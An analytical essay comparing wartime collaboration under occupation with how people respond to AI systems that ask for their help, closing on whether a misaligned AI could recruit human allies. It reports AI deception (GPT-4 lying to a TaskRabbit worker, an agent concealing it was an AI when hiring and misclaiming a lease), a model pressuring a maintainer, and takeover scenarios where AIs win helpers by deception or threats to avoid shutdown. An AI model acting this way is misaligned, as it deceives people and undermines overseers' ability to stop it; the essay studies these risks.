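The historian Simon Kitson says the French police went from enthusiasm for Vichy to disenchantment. Many policemen disliked the Republic, which they blamed for poor pay, political interference and street disorder, and their enthusiasm for Vichy had little to do with Germany. Vichy promised them authority and modern equipment, and in 1941 it turned the town forces into a national police. It also told them to pursue communists, which they had been doing since the Republic banned the party in September 1939.

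A Paris policeman's work in 1940 was much like his work in 1939. In May 1941 the police summoned foreign Jews in Paris by letter to have their papers checked, which was a routine task, and detained about 3,700 who came. The round-up of July 1942 departed from routine because it included women and small children. Some policemen warned families beforehand, but most carried out their orders.

The labour draft of 1943 did more to change the attitude of the French police, because the men hiding from it were sometimes the sons of neighbours or colleagues, and many policemen took care not to find them. The resistance had also begun to kill policemen it considered too zealous. Vichy had won the police over by promising them professional standing, but at the end of the year it put them under the command of Darnand, whose party militia, the Milice, they despised as amateurs.

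Meanwhile Germany was losing the war, and a policeman who expected the Allies within a year had to consider who would later judge his conduct. On 15 August 1944, with American troops approaching, the Paris police went on strike. Four days later they seized their own headquarters and raised the French flag over it, starting the city's uprising. Many of these policemen had taken part in the arrests two years earlier. Some had long belonged to the resistance, and others joined it that week. The records of who did what are unreliable because every policeman soon needed evidence that he had resisted.

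### The threat of punishment

The governments in exile tried to use that fear. In December 1942 the Belgian government in London widened its treason laws, and a year later its Dutch counterpart issued special penal rules that restored the death penalty for collaborators. In September 1943 de Gaulle's committee in Algiers announced that it would try Pétain and his ministers. It soon tried one of those ministers, Pierre Pucheu, who as Vichy's interior minister had helped the Germans choose communist hostages to shoot. He had crossed to North Africa hoping to join the fight against Germany. A military court condemned him to death, and a firing squad shot him in March 1944.

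Pucheu's execution showed officials in France that changing sides late might not save them. But collaborators had more reason to fear being killed without trial. In Charleroi, the Belgian resistance killed two successive fascist mayors, Prosper Teughels in 1942 and Oswald Englebin in 1944. In France, according to Dublin Review of Books, courts executed only 10 to 15 percent as many collaborators as were killed outside the law.

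The effect of these threats is hard to separate from that of the German defeats, because both grew at the same time. The threats would have meant little in 1941, when nobody could say whether the exiles would return. From 1943 officials had reason to take them seriously, and many began to protect themselves. Papon did favours for the resistance in Bordeaux, which helped him keep his career after the liberation. In 1944 many Dutch mayors went into hiding rather than supply men to dig German defences. By then officials had prudent as well as principled reasons to resist, so a late act of resistance is weaker evidence of a man's beliefs than one from 1941.

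Punishment had the opposite effect on people who had gone too far to be forgiven. A prefect could slow his paperwork and wait, but a man who had hunted resisters in his own town could expect no mercy there. Cagé and colleagues describe this as escalating commitment, since each step in Pétain's service made it harder to abandon him. Thousands of miliciens fled to Germany with their families in late summer 1944, and many of the men finished the war in the Waffen-SS.

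## Theories of ruling through intermediaries

Motives explain why particular people served, but not why occupiers with little in common settled on similar arrangements, or why an arrangement that had lasted for years could collapse within days. Historians and social scientists have proposed several theories of ruling through intermediaries, some about how rulers choose their method and others about what keeps intermediaries obedient.

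### Robinson's bargains

In *Non-European foundations of European imperialism* (1972), the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that European empires depended on cooperation from the people they ruled, because no European government would pay for the troops and officials needed to rule by force alone. A chief or merchant who worked with the Europeans had to keep one bargain with them and another with his own people. The Europeans gave him trade, money or recognition of his title, and he gave them order and taxes. His people obeyed him as long as he protected them and shared some of what he gained. If the Europeans demanded more than he could get his people to accept, he lost his followers and was no longer useful to the Europeans. Colonial rulers also spread their favours among rival leaders to keep them from uniting. In Robinson's view, colonial rule ended when the rulers ran out of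 people willing to cooperate with them.

If he is right, foreign rule can collapse while the ruler's army is still intact. The danger grows when the ruler raises its demands, or when people no longer need what the intermediary hands out. *Containing Nationalism* (Siroky, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of this second danger in Corsica, where local notables have long distributed money from Paris. A strong Corsican culture was associated with voting for nationalist parties only where private business, largely tourism, gave people an income that the notables did not control. Corsica belongs to a democracy at peace, so the study is better evidence of how patronage weakens than of how an occupation ends.

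Denmark in August 1943 fits Robinson's theory well. The German army was as strong as before, but the cabinet stopped governing when Germany demanded measures that ministers could not defend to the public.

Germany collected its largest wartime payments from France in 1943, when Vichy had already lost nearly everything it could bargain with. This fits badly with the idea that intermediaries cooperate in exchange for concessions, since Vichy's officials should by then have had little reason to keep delivering. French tax offices and banks kept working even though their government was getting almost nothing in return, perhaps because a stoppage would have hurt French people first.

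### Supervisors who take the other side

The Dutch sociologist Cornelis Lammers studied occupation as a problem of organisation. The historian Blom traces this interest to Lammers's memories of the German occupation in his youth, which left him wondering how a foreign ruler controls a country. In a 1988 article, Lammers described the occupied Netherlands as layers of organisations, each controlling the one below. The occupier attaches its own staff to one layer and leaves native managers to run the rest.

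The attached staff then come to depend on the organisation they are supposed to control. Suppose a German supervisor at the Dutch agriculture ministry answers to Berlin for food deliveries, but only the Dutch officials know how to get the food. If another German agency wants to replace them with Dutch Nazis, he will argue against it, because deliveries would suffer and his superiors would blame him. He ends up representing the ministry to other Germans as well as supervising it for them.

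Van Setten's research, reported by NL Times (2023), describes supervisors much like this one. Each Dutch ministry had several dozen of them, and its officials could do nothing without their initials. Most were well-qualified professionals who valued the Dutch officials' expertise and helped them keep out pushy and incompetent members of the Dutch Nazi party. They also had a selfish reason to keep the arrangement going, because they wanted to stay in the Netherlands, especially once the bombing of Germany intensified. Mazur notes that the occupiers altered native administrations to suit themselves but also adapted their own to what they found, so the combined administration differed from country to country.

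Lammers's explanation fits administrators such as Reeder in Belgium better than SS officers such as Rauter, who controlled the Dutch police for years without becoming their advocate. Himmler wanted arrests and deportations, so Rauter had little reason to protect a force that was reluctant to carry them out.

Lammers, in *Collaboreren op niveau*, also compared German occupations by the highest level at which native people worked with the occupier. This could be the government, the top civil servants and business leaders, or only local and regional officials. He concluded that, other things being equal, both sides gain more or suffer less when collaboration reaches a higher level, but the occupied country may also face greater political and moral risks.

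Hollander's comparison of Jewish survival supports the same conclusion. But Lammers's levels of native authority cannot explain why Jewish death rates differed between the Netherlands and Belgium, since the secretaries-general were the highest native authority in both countries. The moral risk of cooperating with an occupier was clearest when Vichy arrested Jews in southern France.

### Why organised countries get indirect rule

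Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011), in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, start from the ruler's choice between direct and indirect rule. They predict that, other things being equal, the more centralised a subject country already is, the more indirectly the stronger power will rule it. They tested this on colonial empires and on how modern states govern their regions. Naseemullah and Staniland (2017) call the logic the "conservation of institutions". A conqueror that finds a working state will probably use it to reach the whole country through a few people at the top. If every village governs itself, the conqueror has to build an administration first.

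France, the Netherlands and Japan fit this prediction, as do Lugard's emirates. The rest of colonial Africa fits less well. Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, found that the British ruled more indirectly than the French, who had more administrative staff and money, a centralised model to follow and a republican ideology of transforming their subjects. According to the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*, traditional institutions have a larger formal role today where precolonial states were more centralised, but only in former British colonies. How an occupier rules evidently depends on its own habits and resources as well as the institutions it finds.

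The prediction fails most clearly in Poland. Poland had a centralised state in 1939, but Germany pushed the Polish authorities aside because it wanted to destroy the nation, and a functioning Polish government would have been an obstacle.

Iraq had a centralised state too, although looters had wrecked much of it before Bremer arrived. *The American Occupation Regime in Comparative Perspective* attributes the way the Coalition ran Iraq to a national style of occupation that the United States may have inherited from England. But a national style cannot explain why the Americans kept most of Japan's officials but dismissed so many of Iraq's.

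An occupier can rule through local elites even where no central government survives. Germany had none in 1945, but *The British Occupation and the Making of Democracy in Italy and Germany* finds that Britain ran its occupations of both countries mainly through existing local elites. The resulting democracies were stable but gave ordinary people a limited part in politics.

Indirect rule can also be a stage on the way to direct rule. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* reports that chiefs in eastern Congo helped armed groups gain acceptance in their villages, and that the groups then began collecting their own taxes and replaced the chiefs as judges. Garfias and Sellars link the same shift in colonial Mexico to the collapse of the population, which had a larger effect where the threat of rebellion had been high. A ruler may need intermediaries only while it is ignorant, unpopular or afraid of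 revolt. An intermediary who serves well can make himself unnecessary by helping to end all of these conditions.

### A ruler who cannot see effort

Lugard could see whether an emir's taxes arrived, but a ruler who wants a local leader to prevent riots or sabotage has a harder problem. If sabotage increases, the leader may have been idle or merely unlucky. Japanese officials exploited a similar uncertainty when they delayed American reforms while appearing to cooperate. In 2012 the economists Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, worked out how a ruler in this position should use force. Their model repeats the same steps indefinitely:

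1. The ruler decides whether to leave the local leader in charge or to intervene with its own forces.
2. A leader left in charge secretly chooses whether to work hard at preventing disturbances, which costs him *c*, or to do nothing, which costs him nothing.
3. A disturbance of random size follows. Large disturbances are less likely if the leader worked hard, but they can still happen. The ruler sees only the disturbance.
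4. If the ruler intervenes instead, it chooses an amount of extra force, *i*, beyond what it needs to keep order. Each unit of extra force costs the ruler *A*. The whole intervention costs the leader *g(i)*, which rises with *i*, but more slowly as *i* grows.

The ruler does best with a hard-working leader, less well with direct control, and worst with an idle leader. The leader would rather work hard than suffer an intervention. If they played this game only once, the leader would do nothing, because nobody could punish him afterwards. The ruler would foresee this and take direct control, leaving both worse off than if the leader had worked.

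Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible. The leader works hard as long as disturbances stay below a certain size. After a larger one, the ruler intervenes with extra force for a time, then withdraws and lets cooperation resume. The leader suffers for bad luck, since he was working hard when the large disturbance occurred, but he would have no reason to work if the ruler forgave every large disturbance.

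The ruler also needs a reason to carry out the punishment, since using force hurts it too. In the model, if the ruler fails to punish, the leader permanently stops cooperating and the ruler is left with direct control. The ruler therefore uses force to secure future cooperation, and interventions end so that cooperation can resume. A ruler that could bind itself in advance would threaten to intervene forever, but without such a commitment, nobody would believe the threat. The harsher the force, the sooner cooperation has to resume for the ruler to find using it worthwhile.

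The main result gives the best amount of extra force. Let *D* be the additional damage the ruler suffers from disturbances in each period when it governs directly instead of through a hard-working leader. The ruler should choose *i* so that:

A / g′(i) = (D + A × i) / (g(i) − c)

Here *g′(i)* is the harm that one more unit of force does to the leader. The left side is what the ruler loses per unit of harm it inflicts by using more force, and the right side is what it loses per unit it inflicts by staying longer. If the left side were smaller, the ruler could inflict the same punishment and lose less by making the intervention harsher and shorter.

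When obeying does the leader more harm, perhaps because his own people turn against the ruler, interventions become harsher, more frequent and shorter. When disturbances do the ruler more damage, or force becomes easier to use, interventions become harsher but less frequent, because the leader fears them more. Padró i Miquel and Yared also allow the ruler to reward or replace the leader. If the ruler can offer rewards, the two may settle into lasting cooperation without force. If replacing the leader is easy enough, the ruler does that instead of intervening, much as Reeder retired Belgian officials he did not want.

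Their example from early imperial Rome follows the pattern closely. Rome guarded enormous borders with at most about 350,000 troops and relied on client kings and tribes to keep the peace. In AD 9 Arminius, a Germanic noble with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions. A Roman army waged a brutal punitive campaign from AD 14 to 16, until the emperor Tiberius recalled its commander and returned to diplomacy. Rome later made Arminius's nephew king of the same tribe.

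Denmark fits the model much less well. Germany answered the strikes and sabotage of 1943 with force, as the model predicts, but the Danish cabinet never resumed governing. The model assumes that both sides expect to deal with each other indefinitely. By then many Danes expected Germany to lose the war, so it could not credibly offer them years of peace in return for obedience. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that their model does not explain how indirect control begins or ends.

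Rulers sometimes withdraw from hostile districts instead of punishing them. Ricart-Huguet and McAlexander's *State disengagement as a response to low-level conflict* studies the French colonies of West Africa, where the French cut public investment in districts with hostile chiefs. In the important coastal and capital districts, they also raised taxes. In remote districts they collected less and partly withdrew, because punishment cost more than the districts were worth to them. An occupier might likewise withdraw from a poor mountain region, but it is unlikely to withdraw from a railway it needs for its troops.

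A ruler can also try to learn more about what its intermediaries do. *Empires of Blood and Ruin*, a dissertation on Britain's East India Company, describes how the company used petitions from Indian subjects to monitor its officials and intermediaries. The company also protected local elites from violence on condition that they cooperated. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015) applies a principal-agent model to military occupations and includes what the occupied elite stands to lose by complying, which depends partly on what the elite expects to happen after the occupier leaves.

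### When serving stops being worthwhile

Lammers, in *The Japanese occupation of Indonesia in the light of the German occupation*, compared how Japan and Germany used punishments, existing sources of authority and rewards for native elites. Authority is hard to quantify, but a simple calculation can show how rewards and punishments combine with an official's guess about who will win.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Moreau, the head of the district food office, would lose two years' pay if he refused to serve. He would also run a 40 percent risk of being sent to a camp, which he considers as bad as losing ten years' pay. His expected loss from refusing is therefore 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 years' pay. If he serves, he loses nothing if Germany wins, but he expects a punishment as bad as losing eight years' pay if Germany loses.

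Let *p* be the probability Moreau gives to Germany losing. Serving then has an expected loss of 8 × *p*. He does better by serving as long as this is less than 6, which means as long as he thinks Germany has less than a 75 percent chance of losing.

Probably few officials in occupied Europe were that confident in the summer of 1940. *Initial Choices and Conditions* says even the Dutch prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, was inclined to negotiate in the weeks after he reached London.

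Either side can move the threshold. If the government in exile convinces Moreau that his later punishment will be as bad as losing 12 years' pay instead of 8, he should refuse once he thinks a German defeat is more than 50 percent likely. If the Germans raise the risk of the camp to 60 percent while the later punishment stays at 8 years' pay, his expected loss from refusing is also 8 years' pay, and he should serve even if he is nearly certain that Germany will lose.

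He can also serve now and change sides later. Suppose helping the resistance in the last year of the war would halve his later punishment, from 8 to 4. He then loses at most 4 by serving now, compared with 6 by refusing, so he serves for the time being whatever he thinks of Germany's chances. This helps explain why so many officials changed sides late. Pucheu's execution weakened the case for waiting, because it made the lighter punishment less certain.

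### Refusing together

Moreau's risk of arrest depends on what his colleagues do, though so far he has treated it as fixed. Suppose the district has 40 officials like him, and the German police can arrest only four of those who refuse, chosen at random.

| Officials refusing, including Moreau | His risk of arrest | Cost of refusing, in years' pay | Chance of German defeat above which he should refuse |
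|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 12 | None: he serves even if certain of it |
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 75% |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 40 | 10% | 3 | 38% |

Suppose all 40 officials think Germany has a 60 percent chance of losing. Each should refuse to serve if at least 14 others will refuse, and serve if fewer will. All 40 will serve if they expect one another to serve, because a man who refuses alone is certain to be arrested, but all 40 will refuse if they expect one another to refuse. The outcome can therefore change with their expectations of one another, even if their opinion of the war stays the same.

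This is one reason an administration can seem dependable for years and then fail suddenly. It also makes people who refuse on principle unusually important, because each of them slightly lowers the risk for the next person, who may be more cautious. If 14 officials in the district refused on principle, the other 26 would have reason to follow.

To refuse together, officials need to know which demand they will all reject. For the Norwegian teachers, it was the order to join Quisling's organisation. Public servants in general had much vaguer guidance. Karcher quotes a wartime speech by Terje Wold, a minister in the exile government, who said that public servants had to endure "a certain connection" with the Germans but must never let themselves become a tool of the regime. Wold did not explain how to do both, so people in each institution had to decide for themselves where cooperation should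 end. If one official refuses to make lists and another refuses only to make arrests, each may face the police alone.

An occupier can exploit this by putting its demands to each office separately. It can also arrest the likely organisers first, before others know how many would have joined them. Once refusal is general, though, it is hard to stop. To keep each official's risk of arrest at 40 percent when all 40 refuse, the German police would have to arrest 16 of them instead of four, and then find someone else to run the food office.

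## How people respond when an AI system asks for their help

Lugard's taxpayers thought they were paying their emir, but the emir knew he was collecting for the British. What people know also matters when an AI system asks them for help. Some do not know they are dealing with an AI, and others know but see no harm in the request. The closest counterparts of the emirs, prefects and mayors would be people who help an AI even though they believe it is hostile.

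Because no experiment can reproduce an occupation, researchers have tested parts of it separately, such as arguments, excuses and orders, usually in a single session with paid volunteers. In 2026 a few businesses and services began letting AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hire people and give them instructions.

### Persuasion by chatbots

The largest experiments are about political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training and instructions made more difference to how persuasive a model was than its size or whether it tailored its arguments to the listener. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent, but the same changes made their claims less accurate.

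*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of four experiments that compared chatbots with skilled humans. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot or a human for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Chatbots moved the rating by about 13 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The chatbots seem to have been more persuasive because they supplied more information, since they did no better than the debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

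Most of the effect had worn off 5 to 10 months later. Among participants who replied to a follow-up, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Changing people's opinions helps an occupier little unless they act on them. The fourth experiment measured action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

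Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether talking to a model made people more likely to sign a real petition, which is closer to a public commitment. British adults talked to a model for about seven minutes about one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

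The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and the conversations that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. So the models mainly got sympathisers to act, rather than first converting opponents. Many of the French who volunteered for Germany likewise acted on a hatred they already had of the Republic or the communists.

These experiments resemble the part of collaboration that depended on speeches and pamphlets, but the participants gave up and risked less than collaborators did. Signing a petition takes a minute and exposes the signer to no punishment, and the participants had already agreed to talk to an AI for money. A mayor under occupation had to keep serving every working day for years. One conversation whose effect fades within months would not have kept him serving that long. An AI could talk to him daily, but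 these experiments did not test what effect that would have.

### Excuses for dishonesty

Belgian officials who registered Jews could regard the decision as someone else's, and people can use an AI system as a similar excuse. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an experiment in which people reported a die roll and could gain by exaggerating it. Some first read advice written by GPT-2, a language model primitive by today's standards. Advice that encouraged lying made people considerably more dishonest, even when they knew it came from an AI, but advice that encouraged honesty had no effect.

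People exaggerated their die rolls in every version of the game, so the AI's advice encouraged something they were already inclined to do. The study suggests that the adviser served as a scapegoat for a profitable lie. Scapegoating is also part of collaboration with an occupier, and the participants knew both that the advice came from an AI and that lying was wrong. But the lie harmed nobody in particular and served no purpose of the AI's own.

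*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reversed the roles by putting people in charge of machines. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported across ten die rolls. When they made the reports themselves, 95 percent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a program that would report for them, about 75 percent asked it to be honest. In a third group, which only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were honest. People using the dial could set a goal without telling the machine to lie, much as a German commander could ask a prefect for a result without asking how he would get it.

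The same research also tested explicit instructions. Some participants wrote them in ordinary language, and the researchers gave them to 975 other people and several language models. The tasks were the die game and a similar game about tax evasion. When the writer wanted complete cheating, the human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60 percent of the time in the tax game and 95 percent in the die game. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently, but the human results are less likely to be out of date.

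In these games the AI was the intermediary and a human was the ruler, the reverse of a situation in which an AI needs human help. The games are still relevant because they show how often ordinary people refuse a dishonest instruction when the only penalty is a lost bonus. Dutch policemen faced far worse penalties for refusing, and most of them at first did what Rauter wanted.

### Orders from a robot or an AI manager

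The studies of obedience build on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 people in total, and found that 43.6 percent continued to the highest voltage. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate the scientist seemed and how far he was from the volunteer.

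Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, repeated a milder version in Poland with 20 people who took instructions from a professor and 20 who took them from a humanoid robot. Two people in each group withdrew, according to Science in Poland. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference of nearly 20 percentage points between them.

A later study with a duller task did find a difference. Psychologists at SWPS University in Warsaw reported in 2025 on volunteers who changed the extensions of computer files one at a time, while a robot or a human urged them on whenever they paused for more than ten seconds. The university puts obedience at 63 percent under the robot and 75 percent under the human. Volunteers under the robot also took 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 under the human, and changed an average of 224 files, compared with 355. Occupiers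 face a similar problem when officials who dislike an order carry it out slowly.

The American researchers Haring, Satterfield and colleagues found much the same with a harder task in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021). They had people search blurred radar images for military vehicles. When somebody asked to stop, a coach pressed them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner. People went on for up to 11 minutes at a robot's request, but complied less than they did with a person. How human the robot looked made little difference. A second experiment, on people from an organisation with a strict chain of command, gave the same results.

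Employees also seem less ready to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people also followed good advice less when it came from an AI, because they worried less about what an AI would think of them. Their reluctance to follow unethical instructions is therefore not because they are more moral around machines. An AI that gave orders openly might have to do without the embarrassment a prefect could feel in front of a German general or a French minister.

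All of these robots got their authority from the universities that ran the experiments. The volunteers had agreed to take part in research, so they may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. This is the most important resemblance to indirect rule, since people were also more likely to obey a foreign general's decree when it came through the prefect. But none of the experiments tested whether volunteers would obey an authority they thought illegitimate, as the teachers thought Quisling was when they defied him.

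In some offices, AI systems already act through the authority of human staff. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) studied people in healthcare, finance and management who work with AI systems daily. In banks, automated systems approved or refused loans, and staff passed the decision on to the customer. In some workplaces, people followed the system's output by default because of formal oversight, custom or colleagues' expectations. A branch manager who tells a customer that a loan has been refused is acting like Lugard's emir, who issued the Resident's advice as his own order. But the bank chose the system and can switch it off, so the authority behind the decision is still the bank's.

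### Hiring people through an app

The simplest way for an AI agent to get help is to pay for it. RentAHuman, a website that two software developers launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and pay them to do physical tasks. Semafor reported that month that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, and that an agent helping to run a convention had paid someone to bring more beer when supplies ran low. By December the site was advertising more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries.

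The profiles show that a great many people will sign up to work for an AI, or are at least curious about it, but they are not evidence that many have done such work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Most of the employers are also human. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled "human", 72 named an agent or bot and 31 said "other". Nobody can check the labels from public data. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions trials such as an AI-managed laundromat but gives no results.

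Two tasks that Pérez Colomé describes show how little workers may need to know. In Budapest, a man spent two hours holding up a sign that said an AI had hired him, but an artist had placed the advertisement and paid $70. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The advertisement gave no reason, and the video's purpose is still unclear.

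Work on RentAHuman is paid, like that of the Belgian factories or the labourers who dug German defences. Whoever took the Porto job accepted a small, harmless-looking task without learning its purpose or who wanted it. An official in 1940 could not foresee how a census form would be used either, but he knew which government had sent it. RentAHuman workers also face no penalty for refusing and can leave a task they dislike to somebody else.

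An earlier test is often cited as the first case of this kind. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, working with human testers, falsely denied being a robot and got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker did a few minutes of paid work for what seemed to be a person.

### The staff of an AI-run shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, opened a shop called Andon Market with an agent, Luna, as its manager. Luna runs mainly on one of Anthropic's Claude models. It advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's own account, Luna did not tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

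Some applicants were therefore dealing with an AI without knowing it. Those who took the jobs can't have stayed unaware for long, since the shop is famous for its AI manager. From then on they knowingly worked for an AI, but with a good deal of protection, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna monitors the staff in the shop and claimed to have signed the lease, although the law required a human to sign it.

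In August Luna dismissed a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026), the local journalist Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond publicity for Andon Labs. That is a fair reason to discount the shop's success as a business, and the publicity may also have attracted staff who enjoyed the novelty.

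At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, found suppliers, obtained permits and advertised for staff. It sent the baristas instructions through Slack, an office messaging service. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, with purchases including 3,000 rubber gloves.

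Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, the agent suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas later put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

Of the cases so far, the café most resembles the daily running of an occupation. Mona depended on the staff for local knowledge, just as the interrogators in Kyrylivka needed the village head to explain his budget. The baristas corrected Mona's orders because they wanted the café to work, which let a poor manager keep running it. But they could mock Mona in public without fear. A human employer paid their wages, and they had no reason to think the café's success would hurt anyone.

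### Users who wanted a model back

Some people become attached to a particular AI system and will act on its behalf without pay or orders. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, and some described the old model as a friend or said they relied on it for comfort. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite more protests.

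The campaigners' loyalty resembles the personal loyalty that Pétain could draw on, and their campaign changed a company's decision, at least for a time. They knew they were defending an AI, but they were also customers who wanted to keep a product they liked and thought was good for them. Such a campaign can arise without the model trying to start one. It is also little evidence of whether the same people would have obeyed GPT-4o if it had asked them to do something harmful. The second withdrawal suggests that their attachment gave them limited power over a determined company.

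### People who knew the AI was hostile

There seems to be no recorded case of someone knowingly serving an AI system that they believed was working against human interests. The known cases of serious deception or pressure involve people who had not chosen to serve an AI. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model pressured the maintainer of a real software project. This was closer to coercion than to hiring, though the institute reported that no harm resulted.

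People who help an AI without knowing it tell us little about how people would act if they knew. A worker who thinks he is dealing with an ordinary customer has no reason to ask what the customer will do with power, and he may stop if he learns that the customer is an AI. Most of the prefects and secretaries-general stayed in their posts even though they knew within the first week that they were working for an occupier.

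Pay is the only thing Moreau had to weigh in the food office that has a close counterpart in the AI cases. The worst penalty anyone faced in those cases was losing a job in a shop, after humans had reviewed the decision. No participant had to guess whether the AI would still be in charge in five years, or expected a court to punish them for helping it.

Experiments are unlikely to fill this gap, for ethical reasons. No university would let a robot threaten volunteers with prison, and volunteers who trust the university would not believe the threat. The robot version of Milgram's experiment comes closest, because people continued even though they thought they were hurting somebody, but they had good reason to assume that the professors next door would not let anything terrible happen.

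The experiments also mostly leave out other people. Haslam and colleagues found that Milgram's volunteers were less likely to continue to the highest shock when others pressed them to disobey, which fits the idea that officials find it easier to refuse together. The volunteers in the robot studies had no colleagues to consult, whereas the baristas in Stockholm did, and within a few weeks they began displaying their manager's mistakes.

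## Whether a misaligned AI could recruit human intermediaries

Nobody has tested whether officials would knowingly serve an AI that was trying to take control of their country, so any answer has to rest on argument. The two questions are whether such an AI could recruit enough people in the right posts and whether it would need them.

The number of human helpers an AI would need depends on the task. One person can rent a building to house computers, but governing occupied France took about 100,000 French policemen, besides the staff of the tax offices and town halls. If one person in a million were willing to help a hostile AI, it would have about 8,000 helpers worldwide. That is enough to rent a great many buildings but too few to replace the 30,000 policemen of wartime Paris. Most writing about AI takeovers concerns the few helpers an AI might want before it had won, whereas the evidence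 from occupations mostly concerns the many a ruler needs afterwards.

### Allies before a victory

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained why an AI might want human allies. He asked what would happen if AI systems turned against people, even if each was only about as capable as a skilled person, and left aside why they might do so. He started from the fact that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates he used, training the first human-level system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running it would take 10^14 per second. The same computing power could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year.

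The copies would run on computers in known buildings, and people could turn those computers off. Karnofsky thinks the copies would look for property where nobody could shut them down. Human allies could own or rent it, so the authorities would have trouble recognising the danger. He expects an AI would win some allies by deception or threats, and others by promising to treat them well once it was in charge.

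The prefects and secretaries-general of 1940 began serving Germany after their armies had lost. The human allies Karnofsky describes would have to help an AI while its opponents were still winning, which makes them more like Quisling on the day of the invasion. Germany dropped Quisling within a week because hardly any Norwegians would follow him. But someone who rents a warehouse for an AI does not need followers, so such help could be useful even if nearly everyone despised it.

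Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in 2020 for the research group AI Impacts, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a small force can win allies as it goes. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For his final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of them from cities that resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and later ruled through another Inca, Manco, who eventually escaped and rebelled. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, and he too relied on local allies.

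Kokotajlo concluded that an AI takeover might look more like a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers, than a war between people and robots. The advisers might end up ruling both groups. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as a diplomatic process. Each victory brings the conqueror new allies for the next battle, because people join whichever side they expect others to join. Officials face much the same problem when deciding whether to join others in refusing an occupier.

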